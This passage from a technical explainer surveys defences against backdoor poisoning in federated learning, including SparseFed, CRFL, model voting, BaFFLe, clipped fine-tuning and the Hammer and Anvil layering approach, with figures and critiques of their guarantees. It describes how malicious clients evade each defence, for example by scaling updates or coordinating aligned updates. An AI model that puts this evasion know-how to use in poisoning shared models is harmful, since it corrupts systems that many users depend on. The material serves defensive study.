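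Sparsification fails without the norm limit. Panda and colleagues removed the limit in a CIFAR-10 test with 10,000 clients, 100 of them malicious. The attackers enlarged their updates until all k entries were theirs, and got the labels they wanted on every image they had chosen. With the limit, sparsification stopped the attack. The limit alone is not enough either. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the malicious clients, 2% of the total, all sent the same update. The attack succeeded on 100% of the chosen images with the norm limit alone and on 4.6% with SparseFed. In another test with the same share of attackers, the attack's success rate was 25.6% with SparseFed and at least 92.6% with the other defences.

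With no attackers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with the norm limit, 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000 and 79.8% at k = 1,000. The paper's stated setting for this model is k = 1,000, so the 4.6% appears to come with a loss of about ten points of accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that SparseFed lowers accuracy by no more than one point.

Panda and colleagues also derive a certified radius, an upper limit on how far an attack can move the final model:

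R = Λ (1 + 2kc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ)

Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. The constant c bounds how much a change in the model can alter each entry of the next update. The attackers can add at most ρ to the aggregate in a round, and γ bounds what sparsification leaves out. Without sparsification, the number of parameters d replaces 2k, and γ is 0.

This formula gives too small a bound when the learning rate is below 1. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, a gradient of −10θ and a learning rate of 0.1, θ doubles every round. An attacker who shifts the gradient by ρ in each of ten rounds moves θ by about 102ρ, but the formula allows only 11ρ. Replacing the power with the product of 1 + 2kcλ over all rounds, where λ is each round's learning rate, corrects the bound. The theorem also measures size by adding up the absolute values of the entries, while the norm limit restricts Euclidean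 length. For a model with 6.6 million parameters, the sum can be about 2,600 times the length.

The repaired limit is far too large to be useful. With k = 1,000, a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 1/4 (the value Panda and colleagues derive for a single-layer network), the limit grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over ten rounds. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, with the poisoned and clean models ending up less than half as far apart under SparseFed as under the norm limit alone.

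### Noise, and what it assumes about each client

Random noise can hide a small change in the aggregate. Suppose 100 clients each send an update of length at most 1. If one of them replaces its update with the exact opposite, the average moves by at most 2/100 = 0.02. Let the server add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.02 in that direction. The total variation distance between the two possible results is

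2Φ(shift / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It comes to about 0.38. The malicious client can therefore raise the probability of any outcome, such as a working backdoor, by at most 38 percentage points in that round.

If ten clients make the same change, the average moves by 0.2 and the distance is above 0.999999, so the noise hides almost nothing. One malicious client in each of 100 rounds has a similar effect, because its changes to the average add up to 2 while the noise adds up to only about 0.2. These figures all depend on the norm limit, since a client that can send an update of length 50 moves the average by up to 0.51, about 25 times the noise.

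Adding more noise lowers the model's accuracy, because the server doesn't know the attackers' direction and has to add noise in every direction. With 10,000 parameters, noise of 0.02 per entry has a length of about 2, twice the length of the longest permitted update. Panda and colleagues found that noise of 0.025 per entry lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.0% to 70.5% with no attack.

### A certificate from noisy copies of the model

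*CRFL* (Chulin Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses noise to certify individual predictions. In every round, the server averages the updates, shrinks the whole model if its parameter vector is too long, and adds noise. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input. If the vote is clear enough, the server can certify that a model trained without the backdoor would have given the same answer.

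The certificate covers backdoors whose trigger changes each poisoned training example by less than a certain radius. If all m attackers behave alike and we ignore the later rounds, the radius is

σ √K / (√2 · m a γ τ η s L), with K = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two answers, and a is each attacker's weight in the average. Each attacker takes τ local steps at learning rate η, with a share s of poisoned examples, and multiplies its update by γ. L is an upper limit on how sensitive the gradient is to a change in an example.

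The assumptions are narrow. The loss has to be smooth and convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments only on logistic regression. The attackers are all assumed to train on altered data, scale up the result, submit it in the same single round, and behave honestly afterwards. The operator has to guess m, γ and s, since the server can't observe them.

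CRFL limits the norm of the model but not of the updates, so an attacker who doubles the scaling factor γ halves the certified radius. Limiting the norm of each update to r could avoid this. The proof starts by bounding how far the attackers can move the average, and with m attackers among n clients the limit gives that bound directly as 2mr/n, however they produced their updates. For a single-round attack, this also seems to remove the need for a convex loss. With vote shares of 70% and 10%, the standard deviation of the noise must then be at least 1.26 times the bound. If r = 1, that is 0.025 for one malicious client in 100 and 0.25 for ten.

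In theory, each honest round after the attack also shrinks its effect, multiplying it by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where ρ is now the limit on the model's length. At ρ = 3σ the factor is 0.997, but for a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, the noise would then be about 30 times as long as the model. At noise levels that leave the model usable, the factor is practically 1, which probably explains why Xie and colleagues could not certify larger triggers by training for longer. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) independently tested CRFL and found, as expected, that stronger certificates came with a visible loss of accuracy.

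### Voting among separately trained models

The server can also train many models, each with a different random group of clients, and let them vote, rather than making noisy copies of one model. Jia and colleagues (2020) and Cao and colleagues (2021) developed certificates of this kind. A group with no malicious members produces a clean model whatever the attackers send, so the certificate needs no norm limit. It depends instead on the number of malicious clients, under the worst-case assumption that attackers control the vote of every group containing one.

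With ten clients and groups of three, there are 120 possible groups. One malicious client leaves 84 of them clean, or 70%, so an answer that all the clean models share will win the vote. Two malicious clients leave only 56, or 47%, and the attackers may win. According to Panda and colleagues, the guarantee in Cao and colleagues' version holds only if

C(n, k) < 2 C(n − m, k)

where k is the group size and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In other words, more than half of the groups must be clean.

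Panda and colleagues put the usual group size at 1% of all clients. Each malicious client then spoils about 1% of the remaining clean groups, so the guarantee holds against up to about 68 malicious clients in a network of any size. That is about 0.7% of 10,000 clients but 0.007% of a million. Smaller groups tolerate a larger share, but each group needs enough data to train a good model. Xie and colleagues note that the method requires hundreds of models. It looks more suitable for small models than for phone networks. Fake accounts also weaken it, because each counts as another client.

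### Letting clients test the new model

*BaFFLe* adds a vote by clients on whether to keep each new model. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and a series of recently accepted ones. Each client uses its own data to measure how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next. It then runs an outlier test to check whether the latest change is unusual. If at least q clients object, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

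The number of votes needed to reject a model, q, must account for voters who may be malicious. With three malicious voters out of ten, q has to be above 3, or they could reject a good model on their own. It can't be above 7, or the honest voters couldn't reject a bad one. If one honest voter might misjudge the model, q must be 5 or 6. If two might, no value works, because q would have to be above 5 to prevent a wrong rejection and at most 5 to guarantee a correct one.

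On CIFAR-10, with a history of 20 earlier changes, the clients' votes caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. The server alone rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The length of the history can matter a great deal. On FEMNIST, the defence missed every attack with a history of 10 changes and none with a history of 20. When an attacker shaped the update to pass the same test on the attacker's own data, clients missed 11% of attacks in one of three data splits and none in the other two. The clients and server voting together caught them all.

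These experiments used model replacement by a single client, an attack that a norm limit already makes much harder. A backdoor added slowly is harder to detect, because each accepted step becomes part of the history that defines a normal change. The voting clients also have to download 22 models, which is about 146 MB for the 1.66-million-parameter classifier from McMahan and colleagues.

BaFFLe works under secure aggregation because clients vote only on the combined model, but each rejection also discards that round's honest updates. If a check on individual updates removes crude attacks first, clients reject fewer rounds.

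### Retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning means training the combined model further on a small dataset that the server trusts. Fenaux and colleagues adapted a version that others had developed for centrally trained models. That version starts with a high learning rate, which often made the gradients explode in federated models and destroyed the weights. They therefore limited the size of each gradient and named the result CSFT, for clipped super-fine-tuning.

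The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the attack success rate to decide when to stop. Fenaux and colleagues ran 100 passes over the clean data and kept the version with the highest ordinary accuracy. In all 12 combinations of defence and number of attackers they examined, this was also the most accurate version with an attack success rate below 50%.

Fine-tuning comes with no certificate, and it is weakest against a backdoor that attackers have embedded strongly. One malicious client in 20 was enough to beat CSFT on its own. The five defences compare as follows:

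| Defence | What the server works on | What it promises | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFed | The average of the updates | A limit on the model's shift, too loose to use | A norm limit on every update |
| CRFL | The combined model | The same prediction as without the backdoor, under narrow assumptions | A limit on how far attackers scale their updates |
| Voting among models | Many models from different groups | The same prediction despite a certain number of malicious clients | Protection against fake accounts |
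| BaFFLe | The new model and recent ones | Detection in tests, no certificate | An honest majority of voters |
| Fine-tuning | The combined model | Removal in tests, no certificate | Clean data and a limit on the backdoor's strength |

All five can run under secure aggregation, but SparseFed then requires clients to prove that their hidden updates respect the norm limit, and voting requires each group to aggregate separately.

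### The theory of Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing layers. They describe a backdoor attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Detection and robust aggregation, which they call the anvil, stop attacks with a deviation above a threshold δ₁. Removal methods such as fine-tuning, which they call the hammer, stop attacks below another threshold δ₂. When both are used, an attack can succeed only if its deviation lies between δ₂ and δ₁. For example, if detection stops attacks above 3 and fine-tuning removes those below 1, an attack at 2 gets through, but the gap would close if fine-tuning could remove everything below 4.

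The paper presents these claims as propositions and corollaries but supports them with informal arguments, not proofs. The safest one is that any defence that lets the model learn must accept sufficiently small malicious updates. The claim that every anvil defence removes every backdoor above some deviation is too strong, and it fits defences that drop outliers better than those that shrink them. Norm bounding shrinks a huge update to the permitted length and then applies it, and an update of exactly that length planted a backdoor in the paper's tests. Attackers beat the median of means, which takes a median over the averages of random groups, by making their updates far longer than the honest ones.

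Two attacks with the same δ can also differ in direction, in the number of clients involved, in how many rounds they last and in how well they survive fine-tuning. If a backdoor responds only to rare inputs that the clean dataset lacks, training on that dataset may do little to erase it, even if the deviation is small.

Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, meaning that δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Experiments in which attacks fail to break a pair can support this conjecture but can't prove it.

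### What happened when they combined the layers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, 20 clients and the same fully informed attacker as the tests of single defences. Fenaux and colleagues paired six defences with CSFT, using 2,000 clean examples, and looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each pair, up to eight:

| Defence paired with fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed alone | Malicious clients needed for the pair | Attack success rate for the pair | Ordinary accuracy for the pair |
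|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| Robust median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.26% | 81.18% |

They repeated the tests with the three strongest pairs, first on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and then on MNIST. All three pairs held again:

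| Defence paired with fine-tuning | Attack success, heterogeneous CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, heterogeneous CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 12.63% | 70.14% | 21.79% | 97.73% |
| Krum | 19.94% | 73.32% | 11.68% | 97.80% |
| Multi-Metrics | 37.89% | 74.31% | 37.12% | 97.56% |

They also tried four existing attacks that don't adapt to the defence, with eight malicious clients. The attacks' success rates were about 3% to 4%, except that model replacement reached 21.69% against Krum with fine-tuning.

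These are strong results against an attacker with an unrealistic amount of information. But a pair counts as unbroken if the backdoor works less than half the time. Against Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the marked images, which would be unacceptable in a system that reads cheques.

The attacks may also have been too weak. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the first defence is also the best attack on the pair, because it has the largest deviation the first defence allows, so they did not need to design a separate attack for each pair. This argument works only if deviation alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker could instead fine-tune a copy of the model on their own clean data and, among backdoors with the same deviation, choose the one that survives best. Trying that attack would be a much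 stronger test of the conjecture.

The three unbroken pairs all start by comparing individual updates, so they cannot be used with ordinary secure aggregation, which hides those updates. Norm bounding with fine-tuning is the pair that works with hidden updates, but it broke when the attacker controlled four of the 20 clients (20%). Combining the two defences is still useful, since one client (5%) was enough to break either alone, and the pair also had the highest accuracy in the first table.

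### How much clean data does fine-tuning need?

The 2,000 clean examples were 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, slightly fewer than the 2,400 that an average client held, so the server was like one extra, trusted client. Fenaux and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and found that protection and accuracy improved quickly up to about 4% and hardly at all beyond it.

That percentage doesn't carry over to large networks. In a network of a million equal clients, 4% of the data would equal the data held by 40,000 clients. If the absolute number of examples matters rather than the percentage, a few thousand might be enough, but experiments with 20 clients can't show which matters. The clean examples also came from the same source as the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using a trusted client's data, public data or data from volunteers, any of which may differ from what most users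 have.

### Why FLAME alone leaves a gap

FLAME clusters updates by direction and drops those outside the main cluster, clips the rest to the median length, and then adds noise. Fenaux and colleagues argue that clustering and clipping both target large deviations, and that the noise can hide only a few attackers. Several clients can therefore send updates that stay close to the cluster, use the full permitted length and reinforce the same backdoor. This works because, as in the noise example above, ten aligned changes stand out clearly from noise that would partly hide one.

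The size of the gap depends on the data. Two malicious clients defeated FLAME alone on ordinary CIFAR-10, but it took four when the data were heterogeneous and eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a small model with an easy task has less room to hide a backdoor. The attack that Subramanian and colleagues built to evade FedMAST still worked about a third of the time against FLAME, so FLAME leaves some attacks for another layer to stop.

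### Choosing layers

Two layers complement each other when an attacker who evades one becomes easier to stop with the other. In SparseFed, an attacker has to make its entries large to get them applied, and the norm limit prevents that. When a norm limit is combined with fine-tuning, a strong backdoor tends to need large updates, which the limit restricts, and a weak one is easier to erase by fine-tuning.

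Fenaux and colleagues give two examples of redundant layers. FoolsGold and Krum are both detectors, and a single attacker can pass both. Fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of a model's units) are both removal methods, and a strongly embedded backdoor can survive both.

Combining two defences of the same type can still help. When Panda and colleagues added a norm limit to Bulyan, which selects and trims updates by comparing them with each other, the success rate of a CIFAR-10 attack without collusion fell from 38.6% to 10.0%. With a trimmed mean, it fell from 100% to 71.6%. The hammer-and-anvil division is a good first guide, but an operator should test the specific pair it plans to use.

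False rejections from the two layers add up. If a norm limit drops 5% of honest updates and a vote rejects 3% of clean rounds, about 8% of honest work is lost. The rates of missed attacks multiply only when the layers fail independently. Two layers that miss 20% and 10% of attacks would then miss 2% together, but an adaptive attacker looks for updates that pass both and could raise that to 10%.

Accuracy losses are harder to predict. With eight malicious clients, the model reached 80.06% accuracy with FLAME alone and 79.90% with Krum alone. Adding fine-tuning apparently lowered these figures by about five and four points, respectively. With Multi-Metrics, it raised accuracy by about one point, perhaps because retraining repaired some of the damage. An operator therefore has to measure the loss for the whole combination, and preferably for small groups of users as well. A norm limit may drop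 clients with rare data, and fine-tuning on typical data can then make the model even less suited to them.

If one layer flags a round as suspicious, the other shouldn't use that round to update its history or reference. FedMAST follows this rule. When the accepted updates differ too much from its history, it flags the whole round as suspicious and either switches to a fallback, such as an entry-by-entry median, or keeps the old model. It also leaves that round's updates out of its history, so a poisoned round can't change what counts as normal. After a suspicious round, an operator could likewise leave the previous-round reference in a cosine check unchanged.

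The layers can also fail together if they rely on the same clean dataset. An operator might use one set of examples to compute the reference for a norm ball, to test the new model and to fine-tune it. If an attacker gets mislabelled pictures into that set, the reference moves towards the backdoor, the test favours models that contain it, and fine-tuning trains it in. A shared set can also leave both layers without examples of a rare kind of input. If one input in 10,000 is of that kind, a shared set of 5,000 examples has a 39% chance of containing one, while two separate sets of 5,000 give a 63% chance that at least one layer has such an example.

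Using separate sets also lets the server keep one of them secret. In a system like EIFFeL the predicate is public, so attackers can study any reference the server computed from its clean data. But the server never has to reveal the examples it uses for fine-tuning, and if it collects them separately, attackers can't tailor a backdoor to them.
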